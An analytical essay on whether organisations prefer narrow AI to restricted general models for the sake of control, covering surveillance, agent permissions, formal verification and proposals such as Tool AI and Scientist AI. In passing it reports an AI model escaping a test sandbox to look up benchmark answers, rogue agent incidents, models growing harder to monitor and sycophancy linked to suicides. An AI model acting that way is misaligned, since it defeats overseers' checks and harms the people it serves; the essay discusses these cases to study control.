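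OpenAI's reports on misuse describe similar projects. In February 2025 the company banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool that monitored foreign social media for posts about Chinese politics and protests. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help planning a system to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI didn't know whether anyone had built it.

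Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no supplier to object. China's rules on what AI models may output apply to services for the public, so they don't cover tools that the police use internally. A monitoring model also has to recognise the content that a public chatbot must avoid.

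### Data, cost and installed cameras

Most of these choices have explanations other than control. Face recognition needs labelled pictures of the same people, and police hold millions of custody photos. The software converts each stored photo into numbers once and then compares those numbers quickly. A chatbot shown pairs of pictures would have to make 19 million comparisons for every search. Police would choose the narrow system even if they had no interest in control.

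A shortage of labelled data explains why the text tools use general language models. A censor facing a new scandal, like a platform with a new rule, has no labelled posts to train a classifier on. In languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, labelled examples are scarce even for familiar topics. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) describes Chinese work on language models for minority languages, which could extend monitoring to conversations that officials who speak only Chinese can't follow.

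Police also keep old recognition systems for a long time. Police in New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and dropped it in 2025 without ever updating it, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec had greatly reduced its errors for the worst-affected group over the years, so the force missed improvements in accuracy and fairness. New South Wales replaced the algorithm with its own adaptation of open-source face-recognition software, and the Home Office bought another face-recognition algorithm after testing it. Habit doesn't explain these choices, because both had a chance to leave narrow AI. They presumably stayed with it because nothing more general does this job as well.

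China already has millions of cameras installed, so it is cheap to add a tool that searches their video by description. A city that adds this search keeps its narrow face recognition and gains a general tool, so counting cameras or contracts wouldn't show which of the two the police rely on more.

Secrecy makes all the evidence from China uncertain. Nobody has established who made the leaked dataset or whether a government agency used it. OpenAI sees only people who use its own models, so its reports omit agencies that use only narrow classifiers and will make general models look more common than they are. Published procurement notices show what an agency wanted to buy, and sometimes what it paid, but rarely whether the system worked. Evidence is even scarcer for most other authoritarian states, many of which buy their surveillance equipment from abroad and may accept whatever kind of model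 comes with it.

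## Does the preference fade as general models improve?

In finance, content moderation, defence and policing, organisations have mostly kept narrow systems for jobs that general models do worse, more slowly or at greater cost. As general models improve, those reasons will weaken, and any preference that comes from a need for control should become easier to see. The most likely example of such a preference so far is in high-stakes prediction about individuals, where simple old models have stayed in use for a long time. Elsewhere, firms that worry about unreliable general models mostly keep using them with restrictions. More capable models aren't clearly easier to control, so firms will probably still need to restrict them.

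### Old models in high-stakes prediction

The best-known case that safety slows the adoption of new AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It draws on a list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, with a fairly small set of hand-picked inputs. Random forests were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models.

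Narayanan and Kapoor name safety as a major reason. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition in which it will be used. Their example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

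But Epic's tool was narrow too, so the example gives a reason to prefer simple models but no reason to prefer narrow ones. A random forest that predicts reoffending is as narrow as a regression that does so, and organisations on the list rarely used random forests either. The list fits a demand for control, since a regression is easier to check, but it can't show that organisations avoided models because they were general.

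It also describes the systems of a few years ago, because the list comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*. Hardly anyone then had the option of using a general model that predicted as well as a narrow one from a table of numbers. TabPFN-3, which beat boosted trees at predicting loan defaults, came later.

Checking whether the finding still holds would require counting the same 50 uses again, but surveys of finance offer a partial check. In the UK's 2024 survey, the most common models were gradient-boosted trees, which are more complex than regression but just as narrow. About three quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey, which ended in January 2026, still used classical machine learning. In finance, the preference for very simple models seems to have weakened more than the use of narrow ones. Finance may not be typical, because banks have far more data and specialists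 than a court or a child-protection agency.

Narayanan doesn't expect narrow products to last forever. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss why developers currently surround models with specialised code for unusual cases. Narayanan thinks models can learn to handle such cases themselves, but will often have to learn while doing real work in organisations, which is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. He thinks agents that write research reports were more useful than agents that shopped for a similar reason, since an error in a report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

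He would also change his mind if a small team could build an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding. Even one too slow and expensive to sell would be "super convincing", because he expects cost barriers to fall quickly. When they spoke, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. If he is right, general systems will replace narrow ones last where errors do the most harm. The preference for narrow systems would then be temporary, though to an organisation choosing a system this year it would look the same as a permanent one.

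### How firms build and limit agents

The most detailed cross-industry evidence concerns agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in use or in pilots across 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

Fourteen of the 20 teams used general models with no further training, and 17 relied on closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Teams said further training takes a lot of work, which they must repeat whenever the underlying model changes. They mostly wrote prompts by hand because they could understand and change them quickly. For these teams, wanting control was a reason to leave the general model as it was, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, the alternative they rejected was usually a specialised language model rather than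 a classifier.

Instead, the teams restricted what the agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 teams set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each task by itself, but it can't choose a different goal. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

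Teams also limited their agents' permissions. An agent that investigated software faults could read the live systems and write reports for engineers, but it couldn't change anything. Other teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system, and ran automatic checks before using the result. Only one team let its agent explore freely, also in a sandbox. UK finance looks similar, with only 2% of firms reporting agents with broad autonomy.

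Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". The interviews support this, but teams also limited steps because of speed and the difficulty of the problems. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Most builders seem to want control because it makes an unreliable model usable.

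The study can't show how many organisations choose narrow systems, because it covers only people who build agents. The researchers also reached many of them through their own networks. A hospital that considered an agent and kept its old regression model wouldn't appear in the study. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, but those who preferred the alternative had less reason to answer a survey about agents.

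Researchers disagree about whether these limits will last. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to capability gaps, since current models aren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If so, firms should loosen the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design choice. Repeating their survey would help decide between the two views, because their data end in November 2025 and models have improved a great deal since then. In either case, firms would still use general models rather than return to narrow AI, but they would give those models more autonomy if the limits don't last.

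### Removing abilities from a general model

The choice between narrow and general AI is becoming less distinct, partly because developers can make a general model less general. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and from the practice environments used in later training, while trying to preserve general programming ability.

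*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts removed 9.5 points of a gain that would have been about 57 points, or roughly a sixth, so the released model is still much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

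The effect was probably small because finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing the program. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so Moonshot gave up little of what its users wanted. A developer that wanted a model with almost no hacking ability might have to give up much of its coding ability too. Removing data works better when the dangerous knowledge is separate from the useful knowledge.

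Buyers' need for control had little to do with Moonshot's decision. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model and could not recall or stop it afterward, so the company had to act before the release. A bank that runs K3.1 Pro on its own computers gets a model that is somewhat less useful to hackers but no easier for the bank to check or correct.

Developers also specialise general models to improve their performance on particular tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. If a survey asked Cursor's customers whether they used narrow or general AI, they could give either answer.

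### Limiting permissions and keeping a stop control

An organisation can restrict a model without changing it. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat any advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Constantin (2026) describes his seven principles in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nadella says companies should decide for themselves what a model may access and do, and should keep those controls outside the model. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model during a task. Each meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. No model should check its own work, and no important outcome should depend on one model alone.

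Suppose a bank follows this advice with an agent that handles complaints. The agent can read the customer's records and draft a refund, but separate software checks the amount and sends anything above £100 to an employee. If someone tricks the agent into drafting a £10,000 refund, the software stops it however persuasive the draft is. The bank has a lot of control over the damage even though it can't predict what the agent will write. It still has to plan for the agent being stopped halfway through a task, since an agent that has closed one account but not yet opened its replacement could leave a customer without a card.

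Nadella accepts that companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights, whereas engineers could trace a fault in older software to a particular piece of code. This is a reason to use older software or simpler models for the most important decisions, but Nadella recommends containing the advanced model instead. Microsoft sells AI, so he has a commercial reason not to tell companies to avoid it.

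He had a commercial interest in his earlier advice too. In July he urged companies to keep their own data and eventually train their own open-weight models, so that they wouldn't depend on one supplier. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*, points out that Microsoft rents out computers that companies can use to run such models. That advice is about control over suppliers, and a company could follow it without using any narrow AI.

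Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell such a product, recommend many of the same controls. They borrow the principle of "least privilege" from computer security, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. They also suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable but less reliable ones. Narrow systems would then remain in use alongside general models, much as Chinese chatbot developers use classifiers to catch forbidden content. Their number could grow even if general models took over all the work that people see.

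### General models that write narrow software

General models can also make narrow software easier to build and trust. A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas testing checks only a sample of them. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

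The work began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a formal property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, which the proof checker Rocq accepted only if every step was valid. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. Each program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes when run on a modelled computer.

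Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody could read all of that, but the proof checker, Rocq, rejects any proof that contains a mistake. The organisation can therefore rely on the proofs without trusting Claude, as long as it trusts Rocq and the statement of what Claude was to prove.

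This is a good way to get a controllable result from a model that is hard to predict. Developers already use it to write new programs as well as to check old ones. According to kirancodes.me, ten agents working by themselves wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression tool, and proved it correct.

Proofs still leave gaps. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes results from a test of a program verified with Lean, another proof checker. The tester found two bugs in places that the proofs didn't cover, but no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. By the 3/*n* rule, those runs alone would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 35 million, and only for inputs like the ones tested.

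Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the work that remains. But Keles (2026) reaches a similar view in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification, yet isn't filled with confidence on hearing that someone has verified a system, because people mean many different things by "verified".

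Proving that software is correct requires an exact specification, which is hard to write for the decisions organisations most want to control. A compression program has one, since decompressing a file must return the original. A bank could have a general model write the software that freezes cards, and prove that the software never freezes a card unless two stated conditions hold. But the bank can't prove that the customers whose cards are frozen are victims of fraud, because nobody can completely define what fraud looks like in a payment record. Proofs will therefore be more useful for the permission checks around an AI system than for its predictions.

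Even without proofs, general models could make narrow tools cheaper to build by writing the code and labelling examples. In the earlier example, with the general model's error rate at 0.6%, cutting the cost of building the narrow tool from 1,000,000 to 300,000 would lower the break-even cost per error from 900 to 200. An organisation could then run a narrow system on live cases while paying the developer of a general model to build and maintain that system.

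### Does capability bring control?

Better general models make fewer mistakes in many areas, though they may not need less control. According to Constantin, false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. But K3, itself a leading open model, had escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

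The 19 cases can't show that agents misbehave more often than they used to, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and people use agents far more than before. The institute's finding is more relevant to control, because a system can become more reliable and harder to check at the same time. A firm using such a system would then get fewer errors but have less evidence about the ones that remain.

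Firms may also use up the gain in reliability by giving models longer tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, independently each time, a ten-step task goes wrong about 9.6% of the time. A better agent with a 0.2% error rate would fail only 2% of ten-step tasks. But if the firm gives it 100-step tasks, 18% of them will go wrong, nearly twice the original failure rate. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which lowers these failure rates, but an early mistake can also cause others.

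Greater capability probably helps with some parts of controllability more than others. A better model can work from less exact instructions, so people can specify what they want more easily. Its behaviour may get harder to predict as it finds more ways to do a task. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. An operator's ability to stop the model depends mostly on permissions and software outside it. A better model therefore still needs the kind of containment Nadella recommends.

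Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to supply much of this control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the link between safety and success is causal. They may be right, although a few companies are a small sample, and they name social media as an industry that did not follow this pattern. Even if they are right about cars, all of these companies were building systems for the same single task, so the example may show that better control was rewarded, but not whether buyers prefer narrow systems to general ones.

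### Other reasons for choosing a narrow system

Even if a preference for narrow systems lasts, control may not be the reason. Pan and colleagues' interviews include an example of nearly every rival explanation. The examples come from teams building agents, but the same pressures could also lead an organisation to keep or build a narrow system.

| Explanation | Example | What should end the preference |
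|---|---|---|
| Cost | One team trained an open-weight model further because its volume of work made closed models too expensive | Lower prices |
| Speed | Three of the four teams with strict time limits trained their models further | Faster general models |
| Regulation | Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act set requirements for high-risk uses | A procedure that general models can pass |
| Old equipment | Five teams had to limit their agents to fit existing systems and security rules | Replacing the old systems |
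| Lack of data | Two teams spent months collecting and labelling cases to test their agents | Ready-made test cases |
| Need for control | A bank keeps the only model whose error limit it can support with evidence | Equal evidence for the general model |

Cost and speed matter less outside high-volume work. Most of the teams considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time they saved. In the survey, 66% of agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Cost and speed explain a preference for narrow AI much better in card payments, live video and missile guidance than in child-protection decisions, where an agency could easily wait a minute for an answer.

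Regulation is harder to separate from control because many rules exist to give someone other than the manufacturer more control. If a regulator requires evidence that a medical device rarely fails, and the manufacturer chooses a narrow model to provide it, a need for control led to the choice. But if the rules were written for an older method, and a general model with equally good evidence still couldn't pass, the manufacturer would be choosing narrow AI because of paperwork rather than a need for control.

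Lack of data can favour either a general or a narrow system. An organisation without labelled examples has a reason to use a general model, but it can't test that model properly without them, and may prefer to keep an old tool whose faults it knows. Small datasets may also explain some of the old regression models on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, since a complicated model trained on a few hundred cases tends to fit the noise in them. This reason for using regression is getting weaker, because TabPFN-3's lead over boosted trees was larger where data were scarce.

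Old equipment can keep a narrow system in place for years after everyone agrees that something else is better. General models can also outlast better replacements. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study ran older language models alongside newer ones because upgrading would have broken their prompts and tests. Reluctance to change a working system is therefore poor evidence of a preference for narrow AI.

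### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers can't separate these explanations just by recording which system each organisation uses, because several usually apply at once. They would have to vary the factors behind each explanation separately.

Researchers could begin with a choice experiment. Managers who buy AI for banks, hospitals, police forces and less regulated firms would compare pairs of systems, one narrow and one a restricted general model, for a task they know. The researchers would randomly vary each system's price, speed, accuracy, regulatory approval and fit with existing equipment, along with how much data the organisation would have to supply. In half of the pairs, the descriptions wouldn't mention assurance. In the other half, both systems would come with the same evidence of a low error rate, means of correction and stop control.

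Suppose managers choose the narrow system 60% of the time when they know nothing about assurance, and 50% of the time when both systems have the same assurance. A need for control would then explain the preference, and good evidence about general models would remove that preference. If managers still choose the narrow system 60% of the time when assurance is equal, something else about narrow systems attracts them. With 300 managers making ten choices each, a ten-point difference would be about four times its standard error, even if each manager's answers were somewhat alike. The researchers should ask about autonomy separately, so that a manager who dislikes unsupervised agents doesn't appear to dislike general models.

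Managers may not buy what they choose on a questionnaire, so a field trial should follow. The researchers would recruit organisations that use a narrow system for a task on which a general model is equally accurate and fast, such as judging the sentiment of financial text. They would randomly offer half of the organisations a subsidy that brings the general model's price down to the narrow system's. Separately, they would randomly offer half an assurance package with a fixed copy of the model, thousands of test results on the organisation's own cases, and a stop control with a fallback. Some organisations would get both offers and some neither.

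If cost keeps organisations on narrow systems, the subsidy should lead more of them to switch, and if the reason is control, the assurance package should have that effect. The study would need about 160 organisations to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 20% to 40%. To measure the effects of habit and old equipment, the researchers could make the same offers to new organisations that have no system installed. They could estimate the effect of regulation by comparing countries that change their rules at different times.

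The trial would need to run for several years to show whether a preference fades. Each year the researchers would replace the general model with a newer one, repeat the tests, and record which decisions each organisation still reserves for its narrow system. Hospitals and police forces couldn't responsibly let an experiment decide real cases at first, but they could run both systems side by side and act only on the approved one. Armed forces probably wouldn't take part, and organisations that volunteer would tend to be open to switching. The trial would therefore probably underestimate how strongly the most cautious organisations prefer narrow AI.

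## Safety strategies that rely on narrow AI

If organisations that need control mostly restrict general models instead of avoiding them, market demand is unlikely to help safety strategies built on narrow AI much. How much this matters depends on the strategy. Some proposals limit autonomy or total computing power more than generality, and the one with the most detailed enforcement plan doesn't depend on buyers preferring narrow systems.

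### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the AI risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst dangers come from AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. He wants developers to instead build Tool AI, which stays under human direction because it lacks at least one of those properties.

Tool AI is a much broader category than narrow AI. It includes self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general, and personal assistants that are general and autonomous but not very capable. It also includes highly capable general models that only answer questions, so a company could build only Tool AI without building any narrow systems.

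In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people can do without AGI. Many of the most capable systems today, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. Better tools would speed up the work of medical researchers without replacing them. Engineers can also combine tools into larger systems and monitor what passes between the parts. The chapter concludes that "we may lose surprisingly little".

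He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, but he thinks waiting would do less harm than rushing, because almost everyone could still enjoy AGI's benefits later, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. The exceptions are the roughly 60 million people who die each year. If AGI would save a third of them, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. If the delay makes AGI one percentage point less likely to kill everyone, it saves about 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, which would justify waiting up to four years. A ten-point reduction would justify up to forty. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, but the case fails if delay doesn't make AGI safer.

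Some of the benefits may also come from the kind of system that Aguirre would restrict. He wants a national effort to produce provably secure software, but the ten agents that wrote and verified a version of the compression tool zlib worked autonomously. A general model that proposed each step for a person to approve might have produced the same program, but more slowly.

He is less confident that Tool AI would be safe. It could still help criminals, manipulate people and put many out of work. He considers it "probably manageable" if it stays about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, which newer models have already surpassed.

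### How governments would enforce the limits

Aguirre relies on governments, not buyers, to impose his limits. Developers would need licences, and the requirements would be stricter for systems strong in more of the three properties. Many of the licences would require a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Type of system | Before training | Before deployment |
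|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property, such as AlphaFold | No requirements | Possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two, such as a very capable but passive general model | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either limit on computation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

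Although Aguirre argues that "we must not build AGI", this scheme would license it if a developer could guarantee a low enough risk. Only systems above the computing limits would be illegal outright. No developer seems able to give such a guarantee for a frontier model today, so the licensing rule would probably work as a ban for now.

The first limit caps the total computation behind any output at 10^27 operations. The second caps a running system at 10^20 operations per second, a speed that takes very roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By March 2025 no trained system had reached the first limit, though some have probably passed it since.

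These caps are enforceable because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority. The chips could be built to need regular permission from a regulator to keep working, or to block connections to unapproved chips. A regulator could check where a chip is by timing its response to a signal, since no signal travels faster than light. But first the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

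Better algorithms would weaken the caps on computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved as quickly, a developer could match a system at the cap with a tenth of the computation after about two and a half years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it might apply to ordinary computers.

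Legal liability could start sooner. Developers and hosts of AI that is strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could show they had been careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe. This would give developers a reason to build narrow systems even if no customer asked for them.

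A restricted general model probably wouldn't qualify as narrow or passive. The exemption for narrow systems covers only those designed and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. A passive system must be nearly unable to act on its own, even after modest modification. A bank can limit a language model to scoring payments, but the model's training was broad, and a programmer could quickly connect it to other software. The restrictions that organisations mostly use would therefore do little to reduce the developer's liability.

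Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most a tenth of $10 trillion in damage. Aguirre would add personal liability for executives, including criminal penalties in the worst cases, but he agrees that preventing large-scale harm requires regulation.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, would give up AI's autonomy but keep its generality. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to work out answers.

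The answers are probabilities that account for every theory that could still be right. Suppose two theories could explain how a new drug affects the liver. The first has a 70% chance of being right and implies a 10% risk of damage, while the second has a 30% chance and implies a 60% risk. The system should report a risk of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 10%, which is far too confident.

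Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and separate software would block the action if the chance was too high. A guardrail for a general agent needs broad knowledge to understand whatever the agent might propose, so in this case generality helps with control.

Bengio's proposal goes further than taking away a model's tools. A developer may have trained an ordinary model to pursue goals, and that training still affects the model when it can only write text. Bengio wants training that doesn't produce such goals. Even so, someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and repeat the process automatically. The combined system would be an agent, so a developer would still have to control who could use the Scientist AI and how.

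Scientist AI would require buyers to accept AI that advises instead of acting. That seems more realistic than requiring them to prefer narrow systems, since UK financial firms already use agents mainly for decision support. But nearly half of these firms also let agents act within set rules, so many customers would presumably pay for AI that does more than advise, and developers will probably keep building agents unless a law stops them.

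### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft proposes limiting both the generality and the autonomy of AI systems. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that far exceeds human experts, but in systems that "tend towards the domain specific". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, expects a series of specialised systems, such as one for medicine, to be easier to contain than a single system that can do everything.

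Suleyman's medical example is less narrow than it sounds. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases. He puts human doctors at about 20%, but the doctors in that test couldn't consult colleagues or look anything up. MAI-DxO achieved its best score by coordinating copies of a general-purpose OpenAI model, so it is a restricted general model. Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported, which is not a narrow task.

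Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). But its main rules are about how models behave. Models must stay within the limits their operators set, and may not expand their own goals or resist shutdown. Any AI they delegate work to must accept limits at least as strict. They also may not help with a cyberattack, whatever a user tells them.

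None of the rules Gibson describes would confine a model to one field, and rules about delegating work would matter little if Microsoft planned to build only narrow tools. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises a reasoning model for complex problems, alongside specialised models for speech, images and code. The emphasis seems to have moved from limiting what a system can do, in the 2025 essay, to limiting how it behaves, in the draft code.

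BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a model would have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if it broke the rule to finish its task. Microsoft plans to revise the code before training its models on it, so nobody yet knows how well they will follow it.

The code covers only Microsoft's own models, neither buyers nor the law would enforce it, and the company could later weaken it. Microsoft also has commercial reasons to present itself as cautious. Fortune (2025) describes the "humanist" label as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the project as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race but admits that developers of less safe systems might move faster, and that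 companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent this. If he is right, Microsoft's restraint will be hard to sustain unless its rivals accept similar limits.

### Drexler's services

Drexler's plan to divide work among bounded services depends on buyers more than the other proposals do, because developers would build each service to meet demand for a particular job. But he doesn't expect that demand to stop everyone from building AGI, so his plan also needs something like Aguirre's legal limits.

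| Proposal | What it mainly limits | What would make developers comply |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The combination of autonomy, generality and capability, and total computation | Liability, licences and controls on chips |
| Scientist AI | Goals and independent action | Demand for advice and guardrails, and probably a law against riskier agents |
| Humanist superintelligence | Autonomy and, less firmly, generality | Microsoft's own policy, and coordination with rivals |
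| AI services | The task and goals of each service | Customers who want particular jobs done |

### From buyers' choices to developers' choices

Suppose every bank refused to let an AI agent move money without approval. The banks would be safer, but the agent's developer could still sell the same model to customers who don't require approval. It could also keep a stronger model for its own research. If the main danger is that a frontier developer loses control of its most capable system, the banks' purchasing rules don't directly affect that system.

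Cautious customers could affect the development of general AI indirectly, through the developer's income. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion a year to pay for its next frontier model, and receives $3 billion from cautious customers and $8 billion from everyone else. If the cautious customers all moved to narrow systems, the developer would be $2 billion short and might have to train a smaller model or find new investors. If they kept the general model but restricted it, the developer would still receive $11 billion, because a customer that pays per call pays the same whether the model may act on its answer or has to wait for a person's approval.

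Cautious customers have mostly kept using general AI. UK financial firms limited what agents could do, Meta had general models apply its moderation rules, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with other general models. Their spending therefore helps fund more capable general models. Even if many of these customers switched to narrow AI, that might only slow developers down, since investors often fund a model long before customers pay for it.

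Demand for control could also speed up the development of autonomous agents. If a hospital won't let an agent book treatments until tests show that it rarely makes mistakes, developers have an incentive to be the first to build one that passes. This competition should make agents more reliable, but it will also make more organisations willing to let them act alone.

Large buyers can influence developers more directly by agreeing with each other on conditions for purchase. If the biggest banks and governments all refused to buy a model without a fixed version, published test results and a reliable stop control, developers would probably provide all three. This would make the models safer to use, but developers could still train whatever they liked.

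Customers can also build a general system out of narrow ones. For example, a firm might have separate tools for searching the web, writing code, sending email and making payments. If a program passes work among them until it reaches a goal, the whole system can do jobs that no single tool could. But for an unfamiliar job, something has to decide which tool to use next, and usually only a general model can do this well. If designers fix the sequence in advance, the system can do only the jobs they foresaw. So regulators worried about combined systems should look first at what coordinates the tools.

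Aguirre's cap on computation would prohibit some of these combinations because it counts all the computation behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed. Ten models that each took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would be legal separately, but their joint output would have at least 2 × 10^27 operations behind it, twice the cap. The count starts again wherever a person significantly changes what one model passes to the next, so a firm could stay within the law by having people make such changes, though just clicking "approve" presumably wouldn't be enough.

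Firms would have a strong incentive to leave out human approval. Suppose a job has 200 steps of three seconds each. It takes ten minutes without approvals, but nearly seven hours if a person spends two minutes approving each step. Aguirre and Drexler both value divided systems partly because people can inspect them along the way, but competition will push firms to skip those inspections.

### When a narrow system is dangerous

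A narrow AI system can still be dangerous if its specialty is. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives biology as the obvious example, because an expert creating a new bioweapon would need a model with powerful biological abilities, not one that could do everything. The essay predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

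Some of Transformer's examples involve general models, such as GPT-4o, whose flattery of users may have contributed to several suicides. That example supports the claim that AI can do serious harm before anyone builds AGI, but not the claim that narrow systems are as dangerous as general ones.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues took a drug discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and rewarded it for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the molecules, which would have required chemicals, equipment and skill. But the model was very narrow, and the researchers didn't have to make it more general to get this result.

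The usual reply is that a narrow system's risks are easier to bound, which is true of the kinds of harm it can cause. A model that designs molecules can't empty bank accounts or copy itself, so inspectors know what to look for. It also can't make the molecules, which leaves time to stop the person using it. A government can control who may use the model and who may buy the ingredients.

But knowing the kind of harm doesn't limit its size. A model that helped someone design a more contagious virus could contribute to millions of deaths, even if inspectors had anticipated exactly that danger. A general model could add to the danger by operating the virus-design model for someone without the expertise to use it alone.

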